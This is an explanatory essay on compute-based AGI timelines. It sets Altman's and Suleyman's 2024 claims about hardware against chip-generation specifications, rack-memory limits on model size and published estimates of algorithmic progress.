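# Does reaching AGI depend on new hardware generations? Compute-based arguments about when human-level AI will arrive

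## The 2024 disagreement about hardware, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most or all of the tasks they do. When it will arrive depends partly on hardware. The AI systems of the 2020s learn by doing enormous amounts of arithmetic on specialised chips, and chipmakers release a faster design every year or two. Some people in the industry think the hardware already on the market is good enough for AGI. Others think AGI requires better hardware, and a third group doubts that hardware is the obstacle.

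In late 2024 two well-known executives appeared to take opposite sides. On 31 October Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, answered questions from the public on Reddit. One user asked, "Is AGI achievable with known hardware or will it take something entirely different?", a question reprinted in AIwire's *Sam Altman Says No GPT-5 This Year in Reddit AMA* (2024). Altman's whole reply was "We believe it is achievable with current hardware." He didn't define AGI or say which hardware he counted as current. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is "Achievable With Current Hardware"* (2024), called the claim fairly empty because Altman hadn't specified the hardware. He compared it to Elon Musk's old promise that the hardware in Tesla's cars would let them drive themselves, which Musk was still qualifying that same month for much newer cars. The comparison is fair in at least one respect, because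 nobody can check that a machine is good enough for a program until somebody has written the program.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was head of AI at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner. On 9 December he appeared on The Verge's podcast Decoder, where the host, Nilay Patel, asked whether he agreed with Altman about current hardware. Suleyman asked what "current" meant, and Patel suggested hardware "within one or two generations of what we have now". In Patel's transcript, *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser* (2024), Suleyman answers: "I don't think it can be done on [Nvidia] GB200s". The GB200 was Nvidia's newest product for AI data centres. He thought AGI would become plausible within the next two to five generations, each of which now takes 18 to 24 months. He didn't want to call two years highly probable, and instead named five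 to seven years, adding that five generations could take up to ten years. He said chips were getting harder to improve, and he did not expect progress, or the computing power a dollar buys, to advance as steadily as before. When Patel summarised this as "between two and 10 years", Suleyman replied that the uncertainty was too high for any categorical statement.

(One report of the interview, Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO predicts AGI within 7 years*, dropped the words "I don't want to say" from the sentence about two years, and so turned a doubt into a forecast.)

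His range runs from three years, for two generations at 18 months each, to ten years, for five at 24 months. Counted from December 2024, that gives a window from late 2027 to late 2034. His own estimate of five to seven years falls between late 2029 and late 2031, or about three or four generations. Most of the window's width comes from the number of generations rather than their length, since five generations of 18 months would still extend it to the middle of 2032. The calculation also omits the time between a chip's launch and AGI, when a company must buy the chips in quantity, install them and spend months training a model on them.

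The two men disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Patel counted hardware up to two generations ahead as "current", and Suleyman's range began at two generations, so his most optimistic estimate involved hardware that Patel would have called current. Suleyman also ended his answer by saying that he agreed with the sentiment. The Reddit user had contrasted known hardware with "something entirely different". If Altman meant only that AGI won't require a new kind of machine, then needing five more generations of the familiar kind would not contradict him either. Suleyman did rule out AGI on the chips that companies were installing at the time.

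It is hard to tell how much of the delay he expected was due to chips. He defined AGI as a "general-purpose learning system" that does well in every kind of setting in which a person can be trained, including physical labour, and he said that much of his scepticism had to do with robotics. He thought AI systems could do most knowledge work within five to ten years. He gave no figure for the computation AGI would need, so his "generations" may have been a unit of time as much as a technical requirement. Altman, meanwhile, was lowering expectations of what "AGI" meant. The Verge's *Microsoft's AI boss and Sam Altman disagree on what it takes to get to AGI* (2024) quoted his remark, made days before the podcast came out, that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less".

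If AGI is defined loosely enough, the definition alone can settle the argument. In September 2026 Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, more than a year before the earliest date in Suleyman's window. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) pointed out that the term has no agreed meaning and that Huang's post was also an advertisement, since he credited over 100,000 Nvidia chips and looked forward to 400,000.

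Altman and Suleyman also had a financial interest in when AGI was declared. Fortune (2024) reported that under the contract between their companies, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, meaning AI that outperforms humans at "economically valuable work", and Microsoft would have no licence to the resulting system. OpenAI therefore stood to benefit if AGI came early, and Microsoft if it came late. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* that the same deal had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. These interests are a reason not to rely much on either man's authority, though they don't show that either was wrong.

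### Chips, operations and training runs

An accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, which learn by adjusting billions of stored numbers. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many more calculations at once than an ordinary processor. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is a narrower design for the same work. Accelerators also carry high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked in layers and placed close to the processor so that it spends less time waiting for data. These descriptions follow the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

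A hardware generation is a new accelerator design together with the memory, networking and rack that go with it. Besides any gain in raw speed, a new generation can help because more memory holds a larger model and faster links let more chips work on one problem. Nvidia names its generations after scientists, in the order Hopper, Blackwell, Rubin. The GB200 belongs to Blackwell.

The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures the speed of a machine, much like kilometres and kilometres per hour. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats the first as a stock and the second as a flow. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s (a million billion operations a second) performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, because a day has 86,400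 seconds.

People often confuse the two, partly because writers use "FLOPS" for both. In the Decoder interview, for example, Suleyman spoke of future training runs of 10^27 FLOPS, and the transcript explains the abbreviation as operations per second. Reaching that speed would take a trillion chips of the kind just described. Suleyman surely meant a total of 10^27 operations, which is ten times the 10^26 FLOP that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

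Training is the process in which a model learns from data, and training compute is the total FLOP that goes into it. Four numbers determine it:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that real work achieves. It always falls short of 100%, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Take a company with 100,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP/s each, a utilisation of 40% and a run of 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds (all round numbers, for illustration):

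100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Now suppose the company wants 10^27 FLOP, about 2.9 times as much. It can buy another 190,000 of the same chips, run the ones it has for 290 days, or wait for a chip that is 2.9 times as fast. Each option gives the same total, which is the main reason to be careful with any claim that AGI "needs" a new generation. Chip speed is one of four factors, and buying more chips or running them longer can make up for slower chips, up to a point. A bigger cluster draws more electricity, and its chips lose more time exchanging results, which lowers utilisation.

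Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A single chip would need about 27,000 years to complete the training run above, whereas a finished model can answer in seconds on a few chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now let models use more computing power on intermediate steps before answering, with especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A system's capabilities therefore depend on the hardware that runs it as well as the hardware that trained it.

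Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. It matters a good deal for Altman's side of the argument because it can grow without new chips. Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every year (an invented rate), and the same company repeats its 100-day run two years later on the same chips. The run again uses 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP of physical compute, but its effective compute, relative to the first year's algorithms, is four times as large, or 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

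### Three questions in one

These terms help distinguish three questions within "Is AGI achievable with current hardware?" A person can answer yes to one and no to another.

Whether a finished human-level system could run on today's chips is a question about inference alone, regardless of how the system was created. The natural comparison is the human brain, which evidently achieves human-level performance with whatever processing it has. The comparison is loose because brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so expressing their processing in FLOP/s requires what *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes as a rough translation. Price also matters, because hardly anyone would use a system that occupied an entire data centre to do one person's job, even if it ran on current hardware.

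Whether anyone could train such a system on today's chips is a separate matter, and here the number of chips counts for at least as much as their design. Altman himself gave grounds for thinking that he saw it this way. In the same Reddit session he said that OpenAI faced many limits and hard decisions in dividing up its compute. And Windows Central, in *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"* (2024), set his answer beside an earlier report that his plans would take $7 trillion and 36 new chip factories. Someone can hold that the existing type of chip is good enough and also that the world has far too few of them. Suleyman, too, put great weight on quantity. He sorted models into "weight classes" by the compute behind them, called size by far the best predictor of what a model can do, and expected only three or four laboratories to have the resources for a run of 10^27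 FLOP. (By June 2026 he was describing superintelligence as near, to go by the headline of The Verge's *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*.)

Researchers and executives also disagree about whether today's techniques would produce human-level AI given any amount of hardware. Fortune (2025) quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", the large language models behind systems such as ChatGPT. He and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both questioned in February 2026 whether current architectures can reach AGI at all, according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disagrees, telling Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026) that the debate over how far text models can go is over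 and that they will go all the way to AGI. If LeCun is right, counting chip generations is of very little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

Altman and Suleyman don't seem to have disagreed much about method. Suleyman saw "very, very clear signs that we're on the right path" and thought much of the remaining work was engineering, though he left open whether language models could be creative without prompting. *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), a user's summary of the session posted on OpenAI's forum, includes the view that a breakthrough in architecture might help, perhaps one that existing models would propose. So Altman's claim about hardware did not commit him to the methods of 2024.

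That leaves running and training, and neither man said which he meant. Training a model involves running it many times, so a cluster that can train a human-level system can almost certainly run at least one copy of it, but a cluster that can run such a system may be far too small to train it. A program as capable as a person might fit on a single rack of GB200s, while training it by any method now known might take more computation than anybody could assemble for another three hardware generations. In that case, Altman would be right about what current hardware can do, and Suleyman would be right about how long human-level AI will take to arrive.

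## The view that human-level AI needs further chip generations

Suleyman gave no technical reason for ruling out AGI on GB200s. Slow chips alone would not be a good reason, since a company can compensate by buying more of them. A cluster of 200,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that came before the GB200, would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, slightly more than the 10^27 FLOP run he described.

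A better argument is that new chip generations can bring improvements a company cannot get by buying more of the same chips. A new generation can raise a chip's arithmetic speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth (the speed at which it reads its memory). It can also enlarge the scale-up domain, the group of chips joined by links fast enough to work almost as one machine. Buying more old chips adds arithmetic, but each chip reads its memory no faster and each domain stays the same size. If human-level AI takes a very large model that also reasons at length before it answers, that model might be too slow or too expensive to use until all four improvements have arrived, however many old chips its owner has.

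### What each generation has added

The table gives rounded figures per chip. Speeds are in 10^15 FLOP/s and exclude an optional shortcut that inflates some advertised numbers. The Rubin row uses the specifications Nvidia listed in November 2026. The Rubin Ultra row uses the design Nvidia announced in 2025, as Wccftech reported it. Its 8-bit speed assumes that four dies (pieces of silicon) do twice the work of Rubin's two. The H100's shipping date is based on VectorShift's summary of an Nvidia earnings call, which lists August to October 2025 as the chip family's 13th quarter of sales.

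| Chip | Launch | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory per chip | Memory per scale-up domain | First volume shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 0.3 | none | 40 or 80 GB | 0.3 or 0.6 TB (8 chips) | 2020 |
| H100 | March 2022 | 1 | 2 | 80 GB | 0.64 TB (8 chips) | August to October 2022 |
| GB200 | March 2024 | 2.5 | 5 | about 190 GB | about 14 TB (72 chips) | first half of 2025 |
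| Rubin | January 2026 | 4 | 17.5 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB (72 chips) | August to October 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | planned for 2027 | not settled | about 35 | about 1 TB | about 150 TB (144 chips) | 2027 or 2028 |
| Feynman | planned for 2028 | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished | 2028 or later |
| Google Trillium (TPU v6e) | May 2024 | 0.9 | none | 32 GB | 8 TB (256 chips) | December 2024 |
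| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | April 2025 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 192 GB | about 50 TB (256 chips), more in larger groups | November 2025 |

The four improvements have advanced at different rates. Between the H100 and the GB200, 8-bit speed rose 2.5 times while the memory of a domain rose about 22 times, mainly because Nvidia went from linking eight chips to linking a whole rack of 72. Rubin's 8-bit speed is 3.5 times the GB200's (the research firm SemiAnalysis gives the same ratio), but the memory of a rack grew by only half. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is easier to train with, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast. Bandwidth rose from about 8 TB per second to 19.2, less than the 22 in the January launch figures reported by Tom's Hardware.

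In an example it chose itself, Nvidia projects that its Rubin chip can train a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month with a quarter of the number of chips needed with its GB200. Faster 8-bit arithmetic accounts for most of the reduction, and the rest would have to come from memory and the links between chips.

Google's chips make it harder to describe AI hardware as a single sequence of generations. A group of 256 Ironwood chips has more than twice the memory of an Nvidia Rubin rack, and customers could rent Ironwood almost a year before Rubin shipped in volume. Google also sells these systems, which contributed to the 103% growth in its cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). An AI company with access to enough of these systems doesn't have to wait for Nvidia's next rack.

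### Why the memory of a rack limits the size of a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips must read from memory the model's parameters, which are the numbers adjusted in training, and the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the conversation. The arithmetic for one token takes very little time, so reading memory limits the speed. An H100 needs more than 20 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. Operators therefore serve many users together, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them.

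Adding chips helps if they belong to the same domain. Eight chips can each hold an eighth of the model and read their shares at the same time. They then have to combine their results at every layer of the model, and there may be a hundred layers. According to Nvidia, each chip in a Rubin rack can exchange 3 TB per second with the rest of its rack but only 0.45 TB per second with the outside. If every layer were split across several racks, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another.

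So the model should fit in one domain, or at most a few. Suppose a company stores a model at one byte per parameter and uses half of the domain's memory for it, leaving the other half for the working memory needed to serve users. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, enough for about 0.3 trillion parameters. A GB200 rack, at 14 TB, holds about 7 trillion, and an ordinary Rubin rack about 10 trillion. The 150 TB system that Nvidia announced for Rubin Ultra would hold about 75 trillion. Storing each parameter in half a byte would double these parameter counts but might reduce the model's quality.

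Long reasoning quickly fills the memory set aside for users, even if that is half the total. Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates of AI hardware on an internet forum, thought in 2025 that a reasoning model would ideally generate about 50,000 tokens per request while keeping about 100,000 in working memory. Once the memory is full, the operator has to serve fewer requests in each pass. Each pass costs as much as before, so each token costs more.

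A model that is too big for one rack can still run on several, as a pipeline. The first rack holds the first layers, the second rack the next ones, and each token passes through them in turn. Little data has to cross between the racks, and all of them stay busy because each works on a different group of requests. But any one user waits for every rack to finish its part. In 2026 Nesov worked out how long such a pipeline can be. Let T be the time a chip takes to read its whole memory and N the number of racks, with half of the memory holding parameters. A request waits T/2 at each rack for the parameters. Each rack also reads the working memory of the requests it is handling at that moment, which adds another T/2 over the whole trip:

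time per pass = (N + 1) × T/2

He wanted 80 tokens per second for each user and assumed three tokens per pass, using a common trick in which the large model checks a quick guess at the next few tokens all at once. Each pass can then take 37.5 milliseconds, so N + 1 can be at most 75 milliseconds divided by T. For the GB200, T is 24 milliseconds and the limit is two racks. The GB300, an upgraded GB200 with 50% more memory but the same bandwidth, takes 36 milliseconds and is limited to one rack. Despite its extra memory, it therefore allows a model of only 20 trillion half-byte parameters, compared with 27 trillion for the GB200. Rubin reads its memory in 13 milliseconds and allows four racks, or 83 trillion parameters. (With the lower bandwidth that Nvidia now lists, T is 15 milliseconds, and four racks only just meet the target.) This is good evidence that memory and bandwidth have to grow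 together.

Slow models are a problem in training too. Developers teach a model to reason in repeated rounds of having it attempt problems, scoring the attempts and adjusting the model. An attempt of 50,000 tokens takes about 10 minutes at 80 tokens per second and about 42 minutes at 20. A thousand consecutive rounds would take a week at the higher speed and four weeks at the lower. One commenter on Nesov's posts thought developers could tolerate much slower models in training than their customers would. Nesov replied that slow attempts reduce the number of rounds that fit into a few months. That is true, but it means old hardware would slow this training rather than prevent it.

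SemiAnalysis has compared Rubin with the GB300, whose racks have almost the same amount of memory. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*, Rubin earned 39% more revenue per gigawatt in the firm's model than the best GB300 configuration. At 170 tokens per second, however, Rubin produced up to 67 times as much output for the same total cost. Unlike the 39% gain, a 67-fold gain would probably make new uses possible for tasks that depend on long reasoning at high speed, because hardly anybody would buy such a service at 67 times the cost.

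### Nesov's forecasts of model size

Nesov used the pipeline limit to estimate how large the biggest models will be. He compared the size a year's training compute would justify with the size the available racks could serve. Nearly all large models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, but memory has to hold all of them. He assumed that models up to 2027 use about one parameter in eight, and later ones about one in thirty. All the figures below are his estimates, even for past years, because the leading companies rarely publish their models' sizes.

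| Year of model | Training compute (FLOP) | Total parameters the compute justifies (trillions) | Most the hardware can serve at speed (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 2 × 10^26 | 4.2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| 2025 | 6 × 10^26 | 7.2 | 27 |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 10 | 20 to 27 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 30 | 83 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 240 | 442 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 650 | 1,700 |
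| 2030 | 1 × 10^29 | 790 | 1,700 to 2,900 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1,400 | 1,700 to 2,900 |

On these numbers, hardware seriously limited model size in 2024, when companies could have trained models more than three times as large as they could comfortably serve. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released early in 2025, may have been too large to serve comfortably. Nesov guessed that it had about 7 trillion parameters and that OpenAI released it before there were enough GB200 racks to run it well, though he said it may have been smaller.

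That gives Suleyman's argument only limited support. He was speaking in December 2024, when the shortage was at its worst, and the GB200, which he said would not be enough, was the machine that relieved it. Nesov wrote in 2025 that the GB200's family "essentially fixes a bug" in earlier designs, and that even Rubin Ultra could not repeat the improvement. In Nesov's 2026 estimates, training compute limits models from 2028 on, and a company can increase training compute by buying more chips, at least for some years. The slowdown he expects after 2028 belongs with the argument about quantity.

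In his account, new chip generations still affect price. His 2028 model uses six times as many parameters per token as his 2026 model, but he expects each token to cost only about 3.3 times as much, because Rubin does low-precision arithmetic more cheaply than the GB200.

One reader objected that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was spread over 320 chips in 40 separate servers to generate text. If that works, the memory of one domain is not a firm limit. Nesov answered, though he wasn't certain, that the largest models probably can't meet the design constraints this imposes, and that exchanges between racks add a delay at every layer. Another reader objected that the formula relating a model's best size to its training compute came from experiments far smaller than today's runs, and that large runs should use more data and fewer parameters. Nesov said he relied on measured ratios rather than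 the formula, but his measurements also come from much smaller runs than the ones he is forecasting. He also assumed that 200 trillion tokens of distinct training data would be available, and made his later models larger to compensate for the shortage of data.

His own conclusions have changed considerably. In late 2025 he thought that neither GB200 nor Rubin racks would be well suited to models with tens of trillions of parameters, which would leave OpenAI behind Google and Anthropic until 2028 or 2029. By mid-2026 he estimated that four Rubin racks could serve a model with 83 trillion parameters, because he now allowed for longer pipelines on the same racks. His estimates support the general point that memory limits model size, but they changed too much within a year to establish which chip generation AGI would need.

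The forecast for 2028 also depends on a rack that may arrive late. Nvidia planned to put Rubin Ultra in a new rack called Kyber, which links 144 chips, but in July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would slip from 2027 to 2028. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* attributes the delay to a large circuit board that is hard to manufacture. Nvidia had also cancelled its fallback, two existing racks bolted together, after cloud companies objected to the layout. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* adds that Nvidia had dropped the more powerful version of the Rubin Ultra chip, and Wccftech reported a rumour that the chip will have two dies instead of four. If so, the 150 TB system will not exist in the form Nvidia announced.

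Nvidia disputes at least part of this. It told Tom's Hardware (2026) that "Our roadmap is intact", without explaining whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one, and in November it told investors again that the roadmap was on track. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (Tu, 2026) reports that suppliers expected no change to the order of the chips themselves. Both accounts could be accurate, since Rubin Ultra chips can go into the older rack. But using the older rack would be a problem for Nesov's 240-trillion-parameter model of 2028. Four ordinary Rubin racks would hold about a third of the model, and the same racks with Rubin Ultra would hold somewhat more, depending on how much memory the chip ends up with. Of the models in Nesov's figures, this is the clearest case of one that has to wait for a particular piece of hardware.

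### From chip to model

AI companies have disclosed less and less about their hardware, but for some prominent models, enough is known or credibly estimated to measure the delay between a chip's launch and the release of a model trained on it.

| Model | Training chips | Basis | Months since chip's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 20,000 to 25,000 A100s | rumour | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 16,000 H100s | Meta's statement | 28 |
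| Gemini 2.0 (December 2024) | Trillium TPUs | Google's statement | 7 |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | about 100,000 H100s | estimate | 35 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (announced April 2025) | 32,000 chips, probably H100s | Meta's statement; chip type inferred | 37 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | GB200 racks | OpenAI's statement | 23 |

For models trained on Nvidia chips, the delay ran from about two to three years. These prominent models were not necessarily the first trained on each chip, so the shortest possible delay is smaller. Most of the delay comes from production and construction. Factories produce a given design over a year or two, and data centres need buildings, power and cooling, so the first racks are running long before there are enough for a record-sized training run. The delay also depends on when a company announces its chips. Nvidia has to tell its customers early so that they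 can plan, whereas Google can start using a chip before announcing it, which helps explain its delay of only seven months.

Owning the chips doesn't guarantee a large training run. Nesov calculated from Meta's figures that training Behemoth took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only 30% more than the largest Llama 3 model, although he believed Meta had at least 100,000 H100s at the time.

Rubin has started faster than its predecessor. It brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments, and large cloud companies had systems working about a month after delivery, half the time the previous generation took, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). These are Nvidia's own claims, and the time needed to switch on a rack is a poor guide to the time needed to assemble a cluster of several hundred thousand chips. If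 Rubin follows the earlier pattern, the first leading models trained on it will appear between early 2028 and early 2029. In 2025 Nesov expected them by late 2027. In his 2026 estimates, the largest model of 2028 is still trained on the GB200's family, and Rubin becomes necessary in 2029.

The hardware used to serve a model takes less time to change. A company can move a finished model onto new racks as they arrive, so if the obstacle to AGI were the speed or cost of running a model, new hardware could help within months. Older chips also keep their value. According to Observer, Nvidia's finance chief said that customers renewing leases on H100-era chips in 2026 agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, which suggests that older generations are still useful for AI.

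### What counts as a generation

How long Suleyman's forecast of two to five generations would take depends on how one counts them. New Nvidia chip families came 22 months apart (A100 to H100), then 24 (H100 to GB200), then 22 (GB200 to Rubin), which fits the upper half of his range of 18 to 24 months. But Nvidia now announces something new every year. Zuhair's *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* describes a slide promising large gains "every year", though it also reports that a Rubin chip had just been dropped from the plan.

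If every yearly product counts as a generation, the five after the GB200 are the GB300 in 2025, Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027, Feynman in 2028 and an unnamed successor in 2029. By that count, two of Suleyman's generations have already passed. If only new chip families count, the first two are Rubin in 2026 and Feynman in 2028, and at the same pace the fifth would arrive in 2034. The second count is probably closer to what Suleyman meant, because it fits his interval of 18 to 24 months.

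The memory argument is a reason to count generations by the size of the domain instead. Rubin uses the same rack design as the GB200, as Lockwood notes, and links the same number of chips. By this measure, no new Nvidia generation had arrived by the end of 2026, and the first will be Kyber, perhaps in 2028. Feynman should follow with a larger step. TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* (2026) describes stacked silicon and custom memory, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's links will become optical, which allows fast connections over longer distances. In *Nvidia*, Dylan Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) list a Feynman system called NVL1152 that spans several racks.

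Product names are a poor guide to chip generations. In 2025 Nvidia called the planned 144-chip Rubin Ultra rack "NVL576" because it counted four dies per chip, but by 2026 the same name meant eight racks joined together. The ordinary Rubin rack was "NVL144" for a while, then went back to "NVL72" with no change in the number of chips. The Rubin name will also stay in use for years. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) describes a new Rubin GPU for scientific simulation, due in 2028, the same year as Feynman.

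The delay between a chip's launch and the first models trained on it widens the range further. If AGI needs a model trained on the second new chip family after the GB200, which is Feynman, two to three years from a 2028 launch gives 2030 or 2031. Nesov estimates that the first record-sized model trained on Feynman will come in 2031. If AGI needs only a rack that can serve a very large model quickly, Rubin might already be enough, or Kyber in 2028. Suleyman's earliest date of late 2027 falls between these, and choosing among them requires knowing how large a human-level model must be.

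## The view that today's hardware is enough

The size a human-level model needs to be depends partly on its developers' skill, which keeps improving. The same chips that are too weak for a task today can therefore become good enough within a few years. This is the best argument for Altman's answer on Reddit, though he gave no reason for it himself.

Suppose that training a human-level model with today's methods would take 10^29 FLOP, and that the largest cluster of existing chips can perform 10^27 FLOP in a reasonable time (both numbers are invented). The cluster falls short by a factor of 100. If better methods cut the requirement to a third every year, the same cluster will be enough after 4.2 years, or after 2.6 years if they cut it to a sixth every year.

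Something similar happened with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better software had helped roughly as much as two decades of better chips. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) describe this experiment in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, then estimate how quickly better algorithms have improved language models.

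### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The most direct test would be to train a model using older methods, such as those of 2015, on a modern budget. Nobody does this, because it would be very expensive and produce a bad model. Researchers instead collect data on existing models and try to separate the effect of bigger budgets from that of better methods. They need each model's release date, its training compute and some measure of its ability. The data are sparse, since the leading companies often keep their training compute secret. Budgets also grew while methods improved, which makes their effects hard to separate.

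For their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learns from:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model could avoid. The other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the formula relates error to compute. The researchers added a time trend, under which each parameter and token counts for more every year, and fitted the result to over 200 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. People usually quote this as 3 times less compute each year. The interval corresponds to about 2 to 6 times, the same range that Bengio and colleagues give. The study covers only pre-training,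 the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of prediction error. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. To estimate k, the researchers needed groups of models that differed in compute but used the same methods, and they found only three, all from Meta's Llama series. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so reaching the same capability took exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times less compute each year.

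That number is very sensitive to k. With only the Llama 2 models, k is 0.20 and the estimate is a factor of 4 per year. Adding Llama 3.1 lowers k to 0.12 and raises the estimate to a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the estimate ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to exclude it.

A third estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI. Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores on the index, he found the least training compute anyone had used to reach it, then measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by his own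 judgement was about 60-fold.

Anson Ho, who led both earlier studies, reviewed all these numbers in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. His best guess for all of training, including the stages after pre-training, was 10 times a year, though he admitted that this guess might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Times less compute each year | Uncertainty |
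|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | scaling law with a time trend | about 3 | about 2 to 6; 1.5 to 64 with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | mostly pre-training, most capable models | capability score against compute | about 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher (2025) | catching up with an existing level, 2023 to 2025 | falling minimum compute for each score | 16 to 60 | his overall guess is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200 |
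| Ho's overview for Epoch AI | all training | judgement | about 10 | 80% interval of 2 to 50 |

### Why the estimates differ

Scher's number is the largest mainly because he measured how quickly developers can repeat an achievement with less compute, and repeating is easier than doing it first. The later developer knows that the goal is reachable and can often train on the output of the earlier model, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of its parent, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. Nobody can distil a human-level model before one exists, so a rate of 16 times a year is a poor guide to when AGI will first arrive. It is better evidence about how quickly the compute needed would fall afterwards. If the first such model took 100,000 chips to train, a competitor might need only about 6,000 of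 the same chips a year later.

His method also depends heavily on which model reached a score first. xAI's Grok 3 set the starting point for one score, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute. Scher himself pointed out that nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. When a reader objected that Grok 3 and one large Llama model were responsible for the result, Scher removed both, and the weighted average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The reader accepted this but still thought the enormous spread suggested the method was unreliable. The median seems much safer than the headline figure of 60.

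The 2024 study also covers only the period before the first reasoning models appeared. Ho and Berg estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. But these models need more inference compute for each answer, which offsets part of the saving in training compute. If the memory and speed of a rack are the limiting factors, this kind of algorithmic progress makes those limits more restrictive.

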